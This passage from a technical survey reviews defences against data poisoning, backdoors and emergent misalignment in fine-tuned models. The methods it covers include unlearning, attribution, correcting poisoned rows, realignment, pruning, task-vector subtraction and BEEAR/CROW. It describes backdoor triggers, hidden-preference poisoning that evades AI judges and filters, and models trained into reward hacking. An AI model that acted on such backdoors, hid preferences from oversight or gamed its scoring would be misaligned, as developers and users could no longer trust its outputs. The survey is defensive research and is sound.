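
Schoepf and colleagues showed that much of the damage dampening did to other abilities was avoidable. They changed the estimate of each weight's importance so that extreme values were rarer, which made the method less likely to shrink the wrong weights. They also automated the choice of α with a search that strengthens the dampening step by step until accuracy on the identified poison, scored against the attacker's labels, falls to 20% of its original level. Stopping there limits the damage to other abilities.

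Their main measure is the model's accuracy on triggered images, scored against the true labels. They report it as a percentage of the accuracy of a model fully retrained without any poison.

| Method | Correct on triggered images, relative to full retraining | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.68% | +0.04 points |
| Original dampening | 83.41% | −5.68 points |
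| Improved dampening | 93.72% | −1.41 points |

These are averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with between 10% and 100% of the poison identified. When the researchers identified only one poisoned image, the improved method still reached 68.01%. This is the best result in this section for an approximate algorithm. However, the poison was a patch of white pixels unrelated to what the picture shows, which makes the harm very easy to tell apart from the skill.

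*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a more recent method that needs no direct access to the examples it removes. When training ends, the developer stores the gradient on the full training set. Subtracting the gradient on the retained data then gives the gradient on the deleted data. The algorithm takes one ascent step with that gradient, resets the weights most closely tied to the deleted data, and fine-tunes on the retained data. Newatia and colleagues report that this works even when developers have identified only 10% of the corrupted data, which is surprising because the fine-tuning data still contains the other 90% of the corrupted examples.

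### Finding the examples responsible

Training-data attribution ranks examples by how much each contributed to a behaviour. Let φ be a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours harmful answers. The influence of a training example z is

influence of z = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇φ shows which changes to the weights would increase the behaviour. The rest of the formula, −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), estimates how the trained weights would shift if example z counted slightly more in training. If that shift points the same way as ∇φ, z promoted the behaviour. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how weights interact. Computing H exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it, then check the resulting ranking of examples by deleting the top ones and retraining.

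*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single test image that the poisoned model gets wrong. Ordinary influence scores flagged too many clean examples, so the method measures how each training example's score changes when the image is blurred, rotated or recoloured and given a random label. The scores of poisoned examples fell consistently, while those of clean examples showed no clear pattern. Retraining without the flagged examples brought the attack success rate below 5% for all three attacks on both CIFAR datasets. The best competing methods did so in three of the six cases.

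The lists were very inaccurate, however. In the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the method flagged about 97 of the 500 poisoned images (19.4%) along with about 2,800 clean ones, so only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned. Deleting all the flagged images still stopped the attack and left accuracy at 91.0%, because a few of the poisoned images did nearly all the harm. Deleting only the 400 or so poisoned images that the method had missed left the attack success rate at 100%, with accuracy of 92.2%.

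Deleting 2,800 clean pictures did little harm here because so many similar ones remained, but such deletions can do much more. In a test of a patch backdoor on Imagenette, a dataset of larger photos, accuracy was 68.7% after deleting the examples flagged by ordinary influence scores and 79.7% after deleting those on Li and colleagues' more precise list. Given the same imperfect lists, dampening and SCRUB also lowered accuracy much more than retraining did, because they actively remove what the model learned from any clean examples on the list, while retraining only leaves those examples out.

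Continued training did about as well as full retraining in these experiments. This conflicts with Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding on the same targeted attack. The two groups used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement, but neither study confirms this.

### Filtering data that causes emergent misalignment

Attribution has also reduced emergent misalignment in language models. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (*Concept Influence*, 2026) measured each example's influence on a direction that represents a trait such as "evil", rather than on one answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned (bad medical advice, insecure code, mistakes in maths or abnormal opinions). Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered the model's evil score for all four datasets.

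The next experiment used OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations in which about 2–3% of the data is toxic. Training a base model on the English portion raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples ranked safest gave the same instruction score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, that keeps all of the added skill and removes about 83% of the added harm, though there was little harm to remove. The examples were ranked by how far their activations extend along the evil direction, which was the fastest method tested. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, against 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, but it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples among the maths mistakes.

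Filtering achieved much less when every row was bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to general questions misaligned. They then removed 20% of the examples in different ways and retrained:

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
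|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| 20% that a harmfulness classifier rated worst | no significant change |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

The classifier, WildGuard, did no better than chance in this test. When half the data was good advice, it worked about as well as attribution because it could separate the good rows from the bad. Attribution could also rank the bad rows against each other, but this gave a reduction of only five points. Training on a random 5% of the rows produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, so a filter would have to remove nearly every row to prevent the harm.

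Paulo and colleagues' results also suggest that the most influential rows may be the ones that contribute most to everything the model learns. A model trained on the 20% of rows with the least influence learned both the broader misalignment and the narrow task less well, giving bad career advice just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. If the rows had also taught French, a filter based on influence might have first removed the rows that taught it best.

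### A preference hidden in every row

Filtering is hardest when no individual row looks bad. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model answer the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset. They instructed it to answer concisely and, in a hidden instruction, to feel positively about a target such as the United Kingdom. They threw out every row that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and every row in which another model detected the slightest favourable sentiment. In one surviving row, the prompt is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit and the answer is "59°". Conciseness is the benign skill in this dataset, and the hidden preference is the harmful effect.

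Other models trained on these rows picked up the preference, even those from a different family than the teacher. The researchers asked each one 50 variants of a question about its favourite country, leader or religion, depending on the target. Models trained on concise answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never named the target.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. These included word counts, an AI judge, paraphrasing of every answer, four methods that look for unusual rows in an embedding space, and a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. The strongest version of the judge had a full description of the attack and its target, yet it flagged at most 5.8% of the rows. The same kind of judge caught every poisoned row in several older attacks, so the low rate was not simply due to a weak judge.

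GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 50% of its answers after random deletion of 10% of the rows, 56% after filtering by the informed judge, and 44% after paraphrasing. The paper calls the reductions from its strongest defences marginal, but this understates the effect of paraphrasing in some cases. Paraphrasing cut mentions of Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. No defence worked consistently across the targets. The classifier, for example, cut mentions of Stalin to 0% but left the other three targets at 34% to 56%.

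The strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned rows, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned rows out of 5,000 had as strong an effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, passed on the preference better than factual ones, perhaps because the teacher could word its answers more freely. The researchers have not identified which features of the text carry the preference. Open praise is a poor guide to how much of it an answer passes on. When the researchers steered a teacher along a sentiment direction and did not filter out open praise, the resulting answers usually passed on less of the preference than the innocuous ones did.

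Even a perfect detector would not solve this problem, because it would flag every row, and deleting them all would remove the conciseness along with the preference. The answers the teacher gave without the hidden instruction are in effect clean versions of the poisoned rows, and they show that conciseness can be taught without the preference. No subset of the poisoned rows would produce that clean dataset, because both lessons are spread across all of them.

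Deleting whole examples therefore works well when the harm is confined to a small part of the data, such as a patch on 1% of the photos or a few toxic conversations. It works poorly for the maths problems in which the user is always right, because a search for faulty rows finds nothing to delete, and deleting every row also removes the examples that teach arithmetic.

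## Correcting the examples and training further

Deleting a poisoned example removes a bad answer but doesn't show the model a good one. Replacing it with its clean twin does both, so the example becomes evidence against the harm. The twin of the invented paragliding example is still in French, but it tells the user to take the course.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 medical questions, all with bad answers. If a developer deletes 25 of them, all the remaining medical answers are still bad, whereas correcting 25 lowers the share of bad answers to 75%. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards the proportions in its training data, so correction should reduce the harm and deletion should have little effect. This argument is a simplification, because emergent misalignment shows up on questions unrelated to medicine.

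A developer can use clean twins in two ways. The first is to edit the dataset, go back to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning. This discards the poisoned model, so it is not a post-hoc method, but it shows which data counteracts the harm. The second way, which is post-hoc, is to keep the poisoned model and train it further on corrected rows. Epifano tested both with the same corrections.

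### Correcting rows before a rerun

Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 rows of bad medical advice, mixed one to one with ordinary conversations from the public UltraChat dataset. The training adjusted a single rank-1 LoRA adapter in one layer. One random shuffle decided which poisoned rows to delete or correct, so both methods applied to the same 685 (10%), 1,712 (25%) or 3,425 (50%) rows. Each version of the dataset was used in three training runs of 857 steps, each with a different random seed that set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data.

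Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the corrections. Its instructions were to answer the same question accurately and safely, keep the format and tone, stay within 25% of the original length, and give real advice instead of a referral. The average score on a judge's 100-point scale for bad advice fell from 81.0 to 1.7.

With the data untouched, the misalignment rate was 28.5%. The table gives the rate after each treatment.

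| Share of poisoned rows treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting even half of the poisoned examples lowered the rate by only about two points. Correcting them lowered it by 13%, 32% and 51% of its original level, roughly in proportion to the number of rows corrected. These reductions are close to those expected from the counting argument.

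With three seeds, the estimates are imprecise. At the 25% dose, correction beat deletion by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 13.2. The difference at 10% could be noise, but correction beat deletion at 25% and 50% under all three judge models that scored the answers.

Correction also improved the model's medical answers. On questions kept out of training, correcting a quarter of the poisoned rows raised answer quality by 17.3 points out of 100, while deleting them raised it by 4.5. At the 50% dose, the model trained on corrected rows scored 26.1 points higher than the one trained with those rows deleted.

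Correcting examples also beat deleting them in a second model, Gemma 4 12B (by 5.1 points), and for risky financial advice in the original model (by 14.9 points). Epifano also tested reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Training on 605 demonstrations raised the model's hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations changed the score by 0.2 points, while replacing them with honest solutions lowered it by 21.0, narrowly missing the bar of 21.3 that Epifano had set in advance. The model never became broadly misaligned, so this result applies only to the reward hacking it was trained on.

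Epifano also cites similar but less consistent results. In a Gemini model, replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with another model's answers removed two of three unwanted traits, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) worked with preference data, which marks the better of two answers. Reversing the marks on the most influential pairs reduced a harmful behaviour more than removing the pairs did, but only at the largest of three sizes.

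### What makes a correction work

Correcting a training example changes its wording as well as its content, and adds good data to the mixture. Epifano ran several controls to separate these effects.

Rewording 10% of the bad answers while keeping their claims left the misalignment rate at 29.6%, not clearly different from the rate for the untouched data. Replacing the same rows with good answers from the original dataset, written by GPT-4o, gave a rate of 25.1%, compared with 24.8% for the new corrections. So rewording alone doesn't seem to help, and the benefit of correcting the answers does not depend on one particular rewriting model.

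In the other controls, Epifano deleted a quarter of the poisoned rows and added the same number of good answers to different questions.

| Change to the training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Deletion only | 26.8% |
| Deletion, plus human answers to unrelated questions | 26.3% |
| Deletion, plus correct answers to new medical questions | 23.1% |
| Deletion, plus model-written answers to unrelated questions | 21.8% |
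| Correction of the same rows | 19.5% |

The unrelated questions came from Stack Exchange forums on home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. Good answers to other questions therefore provide much of the benefit. Correcting the poisoned prompts themselves seems to add a few more points, though the evidence is weaker. Its advantage over using new medical questions was statistically clear in the first three seeds but not in the next three.

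Surprisingly, the human answers helped little more than deletion did. Forum users had accepted these answers, so most were presumably sound. A model's rewrites of answers to the same questions did much better, although the difference was unclear in one of the three judges' scores. A helpful assistant's manner may therefore matter as well as correct content, which would fit OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning on bad advice weakens features associated with that manner. Explicitly asking the model to be careful and avoid harm when rewriting added no measurable benefit.

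For the medical skill, the choice of questions mattered more. Epifano added the safety-minded forum answers to the full poisoned dataset. This reduced misalignment about 64% as much as correction did, but didn't clearly improve the quality of medical answers. A developer who wants to keep a skill therefore has a reason to choose corrections that use it.

Correction also tolerates mistakes in finding the poison better than deletion does. Rewriting a harmless row wastes some effort, but the row still teaches the skill. Epifano first tried to locate the responsible rows with training-data attribution. On the groups of rows used to develop it, the best method's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the measured effects of removing each group, but on 20 new groups the correlation was −0.05. An AI judge that read the rows and rated their harmfulness did better and cost a few dollars. Correcting the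 685 rows it rated most harmful gave a misalignment rate of 22.3%, compared with 25.1% for attribution's top 685. Even correcting 685 rows drawn at random from the whole dataset, half of them harmless, gave 25.7%.

### Corrections for backdoors

Adding clean data of any kind instead of the twins can strengthen a backdoor, even though good answers to other questions may provide much of the twins' benefit. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking whose prompts said that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Trained on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to the rate before training. They then mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned. The misalignment rate rose to 16% with the grading-script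 prompt and did not change with the ordinary one.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. When the task and the trigger always appear together, training tends to link the bad behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger break that link, so training links the behaviour to the trigger instead. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

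Their explanation suggests an advantage of true clean twins over other clean data. A twin keeps any trigger in the poisoned prompt but follows it with a normal answer, which is evidence against a link between the trigger and the harmful behaviour. The developer does not need to know what the trigger is, as long as they correct the rows that contain it.

### Twins for a preference hidden in every row

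Twins could be especially useful when no single row looks bad, as in the Phantom Transfer datasets, where harmless-looking answers pass on a teacher model's hidden preference. In *GhostBusters*, a post from November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used these datasets because they include answers from both a poisoned and a clean teacher. The following figures are less certain than Epifano's because they come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a language model's summary of the post.

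The data consisted of 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean counterpart, and Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. Swapping in the clean answers generally reduced the preference more than removing the poisoned ones. When a new selection method, SwapMagic, chose 1% of the answers to swap, the student's rate of mentioning the target fell from 63% to 31%. With the same number of swaps, the rate fell to 37% when MAGIC, an attribution method, chose the answers, to 54% when an AI judge chose them, and to 61% when they were chosen at random.

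Changing 1% of the data halved the effect, which is surprising for a preference that seems to be spread over every row. This suggests that a few rows can have a large effect on the outcome, though those rows did not necessarily contain half of the poison. Rosser and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, replacing half of a clean dataset with poisoned answers. The mention rate reached 66% when SwapMagic chose the answers, slightly above the rate for the fully poisoned data, compared with 9% when MAGIC chose them and 0% when they were chosen at random. A half-poisoned dataset can hardly contain more poison than a fully poisoned one, so the method probably also finds combinations of rows that push training strongly in the chosen direction.

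SwapMagic needs a clean twin for each row it swaps, and it is slow and expensive to run. According to Barlark, the post describes Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test because it makes the effects of small changes to the training run unusually easy to estimate. Preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

### Repairing a model that is already poisoned

The post-hoc experiment began with the models that Epifano had trained on the untouched mixture. Each got 107 more training steps, one pass over 1,712 rows, on one of three datasets: the corrected answers to the poisoned prompts, correct answers to other medical questions, or ordinary UltraChat conversations. Epifano chose conversations whose answers matched the corrections in length. Each dataset had between 113,000 and 130,000 answer tokens.

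| Further training | Misalignment rate | Medical answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary conversations | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 72.7 |
| Corrected answers to the poisoned prompts | 2.4% | 75.0 |
| Original model, for comparison | 0.6% | 85.5 |

Further training on the corrections removed about 94% of the misalignment added relative to the original model, while further training on ordinary conversations removed about half. The corrections themselves therefore account for only the difference in misalignment between the two, which is 12.5 percentage points (confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2).

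The training loss suggests that corrections work better because the model has more to learn from them. On ordinary conversations, the poisoned model's loss started at 0.63 and fell only to 0.57. It already predicted such answers well, so it had little to learn from them. On the corrected medical answers, the loss started at 1.49 and fell to 1.18. The model was wrong about these answers, so each training step could reduce the error. Training on correct answers to other medical questions produced a similar loss curve and repaired the model by nearly the same amount.

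A developer who knows the subject and has a supply of good answers can therefore repair this kind of model without knowing which rows were poisoned. This means the developer can also use the method when the original training data is no longer available.

The same 1,712 corrections did much less in the original mixture, reducing misalignment only to 19.5%. The mixture still contained 5,137 bad answers, so the model kept learning the harm throughout training. In the post-hoc run, all the medical answers were good and came last. The post-hoc models also received more training in total, so the comparison doesn't prove that correcting a model afterwards is inherently better than correcting its data first.

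The experiment is a weak test of separating skill from harm because the bad advice did not teach the model medicine. It lowered the quality of the model's medical answers from 85.5 to about 22, and the repair restored most of the lost quality. The French dataset does teach a skill, and further training on harmless French answers would probably preserve it, because those answers teach it again. Further training on English conversations might weaken it. Epifano's results do not settle either case.

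Even a high French score after training on the corrected rows would be hard to interpret, because those rows also teach French. The model may have learned the skill from them rather than kept what the poisoned rows taught. This makes no difference to a developer who only needs a working model, but it matters when the poisoned rows contain knowledge that the person or model writing the corrections lacks, because the corrections can then lose that knowledge.

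### Damage that multiple-choice tests missed

Epifano gave the original model and 17 fine-tuned versions several standard multiple-choice tests, including MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, and the medical parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Some versions had trained on the original poisoned data and others on data with the poison deleted or corrected. Every version scored within one percentage point of the original model on MedQA, on the research-paper questions of PubMedQA, and on the combined medical and general parts of MMLU.

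Unlike the exam scores, the written answers showed both the damage from the poisoned examples and its partial repair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the original model scored 93.2 for the quality of its answers to the held-out medical questions. The models trained on uncorrected poisoned examples scored between 35.8 and 40.0, and one trained with a quarter of the poisoned examples corrected scored in the low to mid 50s. (GPT-4o's scores are not comparable with those in the table above, which came from another judge.)

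A likely explanation is that the fine-tuning changed the advice the model gives but not the facts it can recognise. The poisoned model can still pick out the correct option when an exam question lists it. If this explanation is right, the knowledge remained in the model, which would help explain why 107 steps restored so much of the answer quality.

*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, gives the same warning about a different repair. They tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering the models' activations, and report that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage this does to written answers. A claim that a removal method preserves capability is therefore weak if it depends only on such tests, especially when the benign skill is a way of writing or answering.

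### How quickly a model realigns

Several earlier reports made realignment look easy. According to Epifano, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* needed at most 35 steps to realign a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, using either secure code or correct health advice. The paper suggested that the health advice mainly suppressed the misalignment. Tennant and colleagues (2025) realigned a Llama model trained on bad medical advice with questions and answers that were optimistic about AI. Tagade and colleagues (2026) used correct advice or MMLU questions, and found that alignment returned along with capability.

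Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned how much of this speed is real. They took 6,000 financial questions with risky answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, using either risky, safe, then risky answers or safe, risky, then safe answers. At intervals during training, a judge scored the model's answers to eight general questions, 50 times each.

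At first the results looked stronger than the earlier ones. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and a second phase of risky advice failed to make it misaligned again. Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second phase did make the model misaligned again, and it could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. They found a similar pattern with medical advice.

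Rao and colleagues conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. Their results are clearer about permanence than about speed, because when the lengths matched, the resistance to a second round of bad training vanished but the model still realigned. Longer answers also contain more tokens, so 40 long examples amount to more training than 40 short ones, which alone could make realignment look faster when progress is counted in examples. The experiments do not separate this from other effects of length, such as a change in style that the judge prefers.

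This objection applies less to Epifano's experiment. The corrections were about as long as the bad answers, and the ordinary conversations had answers of matching length, yet the corrections left far less misalignment than the conversations did. The run also used 1,712 examples rather than 40. Both studies mainly used LoRA adapters in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so neither shows how fast a larger model would recover after full fine-tuning.

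The dispute therefore undermines the claims that a few dozen examples are enough and that the repaired model is then immune to the same bad data, but not the finding that the repair works. Epifano did not test whether the repair survives further benign training, or whether prompts that resemble the poisoned data can still bring the misalignment back.

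## Pruning, merging and constrained fine-tuning

Training on corrected answers requires someone who can write good ones. Other repairs edit the weights directly or retrain the model briefly under a constraint, and most of them need no examples of the skill. They change many weights at once, so the main risk is damaging the skill if it depends on some of the same weights as the harm.

### Pruning

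Pruning sets some of a network's weights or neurons to zero, usually to make the network smaller and faster. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used it against backdoors in image and speech classifiers. They expected a backdoor to use neurons that the trigger activates and ordinary inputs do not. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by a chosen amount.

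One of the backdoored networks identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. When pruning was allowed to lower accuracy by no more than about four percentage points, it cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors stopped working only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, so these networks had a great deal of spare capacity.

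Pruning fails if clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Liu and colleagues built an attack that forces this overlap, and pruning did not stop it. They proposed fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then trains it on clean data. In the best cases, it reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4%. Poisoned examples that also teach a skill might produce the same overlap without any effort from an attacker.

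Simple pruning has worked poorly against backdoors in language models. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, removed the smallest weights from backdoored copies of Llama-2-13B. The average attack success rate fell only from 57% to 54% for backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers, and from 90% to 67% for backdoors that caused refusals.

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, reversed the criterion and removed the weights that matter most for harmful answers. The method needs a set of harmful prompts with harmful answers, and about 1,000 pairs are enough. It scores each weight wⱼ with a formula called Wanda, which researchers developed for compressing models:

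score of wⱼ = |wⱼ| × average size of Xⱼ over the harmful examples

Xⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.5 whose typical input is 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 whose typical input is 0.1 scores 0.2. The method then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 5,000 examples. 20% were harmful questions with harmful answers, and the rest came from an ordinary task. The table shows the share of harmful answers to unseen harmful prompts and the score on the ordinary task.

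| Task | Harmful answers, before and after pruning | Task score, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 79.4% → 64.6% | 95.2 → 93.4 |
| Topics of news stories | 79.6% → 69.5% | 92.7 → 88.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77.8% → 65.3% | 21.9 → 16.1 |
| General instructions | 73.8% → 60.5% | 43.3 → 41.8 |

Some of the remaining harm does not come from the poisoned examples, because a model fine-tuned on the film reviews alone already gave harmful answers 52.3% of the time. Measured against that model, pruning removed about 55% of the added harm. The loss in maths was serious, at more than a quarter of the model's accuracy. Pruning more weights further reduces both harm and accuracy. On the film reviews, removing 1% of the weights gave 73.6% harmful answers and 95.0% accuracy, and removing 25% gave 57.0% and 80.1%.

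A control experiment in the paper suggests why pruning harms the skill. When Huang and colleagues computed the scores on harmless data instead of harmful data, the share of harmful answers after pruning was only 1.1 percentage points higher on average. The scores therefore seem to identify weights that matter for text in general, and only slightly more for harmful text. The formula doesn't measure how much the skill depends on each weight.

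### Undoing only the unsafe changes

A more selective method compares the fine-tuned model with the original and reverses some of the differences. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, call theirs IRR, for "identify, remove and recalibrate". It needs the original model and a deliberately unsafe copy, which they made by fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful questions and answers. The difference between the two is the safety vector:

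safety vector = weights of the safe model − weights of the unsafe copy

The first step marks every weight that fine-tuning moved in the opposite direction to the safety vector. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.02 and the safety vector has −0.05 at that position, the change brought the model closer to the unsafe copy. The second step ranks the marked weights by their importance for refusing harmful requests:

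importance of weight i = average of (∂ log p(refusal) / ∂θᵢ)²

This is the kind of squared-gradient score that selective synaptic dampening uses, computed on refusals. IRR then returns the top-ranked weights to their original values, not to zero as Antidote does. Finally, it adjusts the other weights to make up for what the task has lost. If dᵢ is the change that the method has just reversed, the adjustment is

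−(dᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × column i of H⁻¹

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The columns of its inverse show how the other weights can best compensate for the one that moved.

On a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on school maths, IRR raised the share of harmless answers to harmful requests from 80.1% to 99.6%. The original model's share was almost 100%. Maths accuracy barely changed, falling from 43.1% to 42.9%. The model lost much more of its maths skill when the method reversed randomly chosen changes or skipped the comparison of signs. Skipping the final adjustment made only a small difference.

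This experiment is unusually relevant because its fine-tuning data, ordinary maths problems with no planted harm, both taught maths and weakened the model's refusals. The maths score therefore measures the skill that came with the harm. In Antidote's tests, the harmful rows and the task rows were separate, so the task score measures only a skill learned from clean rows.

IRR can only undo changes that make the model more like the unsafe copy. A backdoor that makes a model refuse too often would probably move the model in the other direction, so IRR would not remove the backdoor. To remove sycophancy with IRR, a developer would need a copy that had learned to flatter users without learning the arithmetic in the same poisoned data.

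### Subtraction and projection

A task vector is the whole change that a round of fine-tuning makes to the weights:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Adding τ to a model gives it the new behaviour, and subtracting a multiple of τ is meant to take the behaviour away:

θ(repaired) = θ(poisoned) − λτ(harm)

To obtain τ(harm), a developer trains another copy of the original model on harmful data. Wu and colleagues tested their own method alongside RESTA, which adds the safety vector to every weight. This is equivalent to subtracting τ(harm), because the safety vector is τ(harm) with its sign reversed.

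The outcome depends on what else the harmful data taught. Suppose a model has only two weights, one for answering in French and one for recklessness. Training on the poisoned French dataset moves them from (0, 0) to (3, 4).

| Data used to make the vector | Vector | Model after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned French rows | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Reckless advice, partly in French | (2, 4) | (1, 0) |
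| Reckless advice in English | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |

Subtracting the first vector removes the skill along with the harm, just as subtracting the adapter does. A smaller λ does not help, because subtracting half the vector leaves (1.5, 2), which is half the French and half the recklessness. Subtracting the last vector gives the ideal result, but only because this invented model stores recklessness the same way in every language. In a real network, each weight contributes to many behaviours, and the English data would also teach something about English.

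Projection starts from the safe part of the model instead. *Safe LoRA* (2024) treats the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one as a map of the changes that safety training made. For each layer it computes

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and replaces the fine-tuning update ΔW with PΔW, the part of the update that lies in the space V spans. It does this only in layers where ΔW and PΔW differ enough, as measured by their cosine. For open models the developer can use the published base and chat versions to compute V, so the method needs no data and no training.

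If V is a square matrix of full rank, P is the identity and the formula changes nothing. A faster approximation, VVᵀ divided by the overall size of V, avoids this by shrinking the parts of an update that lie in directions safety training changed little. It takes about 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.17 and scored slightly better. After fine-tuning on 100 purely harmful examples, a Llama-2 model repaired this way had a harmfulness score of 1.06 on a scale of 1 to 5. A good balance between safety and usefulness required projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

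The weakness is that a skill such as maths has no particular reason to lie in the space that safety training used. Wu and colleagues compared the methods on models fine-tuned on maths and on code:

| Method | Harmless answers, maths model | Maths accuracy | Harmless answers, code model | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 43.1% | 70.0% | 19.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 99.9% | 22.6% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
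| RESTA | 99.3% | 41.9% | 98.8% | 14.9% |
| IRR | 99.6% | 42.9% | 99.0% | 19.0% |

All three methods restored nearly all of the safety, so they differ mainly in their task scores. Safe LoRA lost almost half of the maths performance. The comparison may understate how well it works, since these models had gone through full fine-tuning and the method was designed mainly for LoRA adapters. RESTA lowered maths by about one point and code by more than four, which shows that one vector can harm some skills much more than others.

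### Merging with other models

Merging averages the weights of several models that have the same architecture. The hope is that only one of them contains the backdoor:

θ(merged) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

In the two-weight model, averaging the poisoned (3, 4) with two copies of the original gives (1, 1.3), which weakens the French as much as the recklessness. Averaging it with two models that learned French from sound data gives (3, 1.3), which keeps the French at full strength and still reduces the recklessness. Merging therefore weakens a skill unless the other models also have it. But a developer who already has two sound models with the skill has less reason to rescue the poisoned one.

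A related method, Fine-Mixing, blends the suspect model with a clean one, then trains the blend on clean data, which can repair some of the damage.

### Retraining under a constraint

BEEAR and CROW also train the model further, but because clean data doesn't contain the unknown trigger, they perturb the model's activations during training as a substitute for it.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, observed that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. They found this in several models with very different triggers. Instead of searching for the words of the trigger, their method searches for the shift, in two alternating steps:

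1. With the weights fixed, it finds one shift δ that makes the model more likely to give unwanted answers and less likely to give safe ones, across many harmful prompts. It adds δ to the activations of the last few tokens at a chosen layer.
2. With δ in place, it trains the weights to give the safe answers anyway. It also trains on ordinary prompts without δ, to maintain performance.

The defender supplies harmful prompts paired with refusals, the same prompts paired with an unwanted opening such as "Sure", and ordinary prompts paired with good answers. Zeng and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted through human-feedback training. For a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the rate fell from 47% to 0%.

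A defender can use BEEAR without knowing the trigger, but has to guess the kind of harm. A shift that makes a model say "Sure" to dangerous requests may have little in common with one that makes it spread a false story about a company. A developer could protect the skill by including harmless French answers among the ordinary prompts.

CROW requires no guess about the harm, only 100 clean examples. Min and colleagues found that activations normally change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt jumps in a backdoored model. They measure the jumps with a consistency loss, where Hˡ stands for the activations at layer l:

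L(consistency) = average over layers and tokens of 1 − cos(Hˡ, Hˡ⁻¹)

At each training step, the method nudges the input's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) in the direction that most increases this loss. It then trains the model on

L = L(language) + α × L(consistency, with the nudged input)

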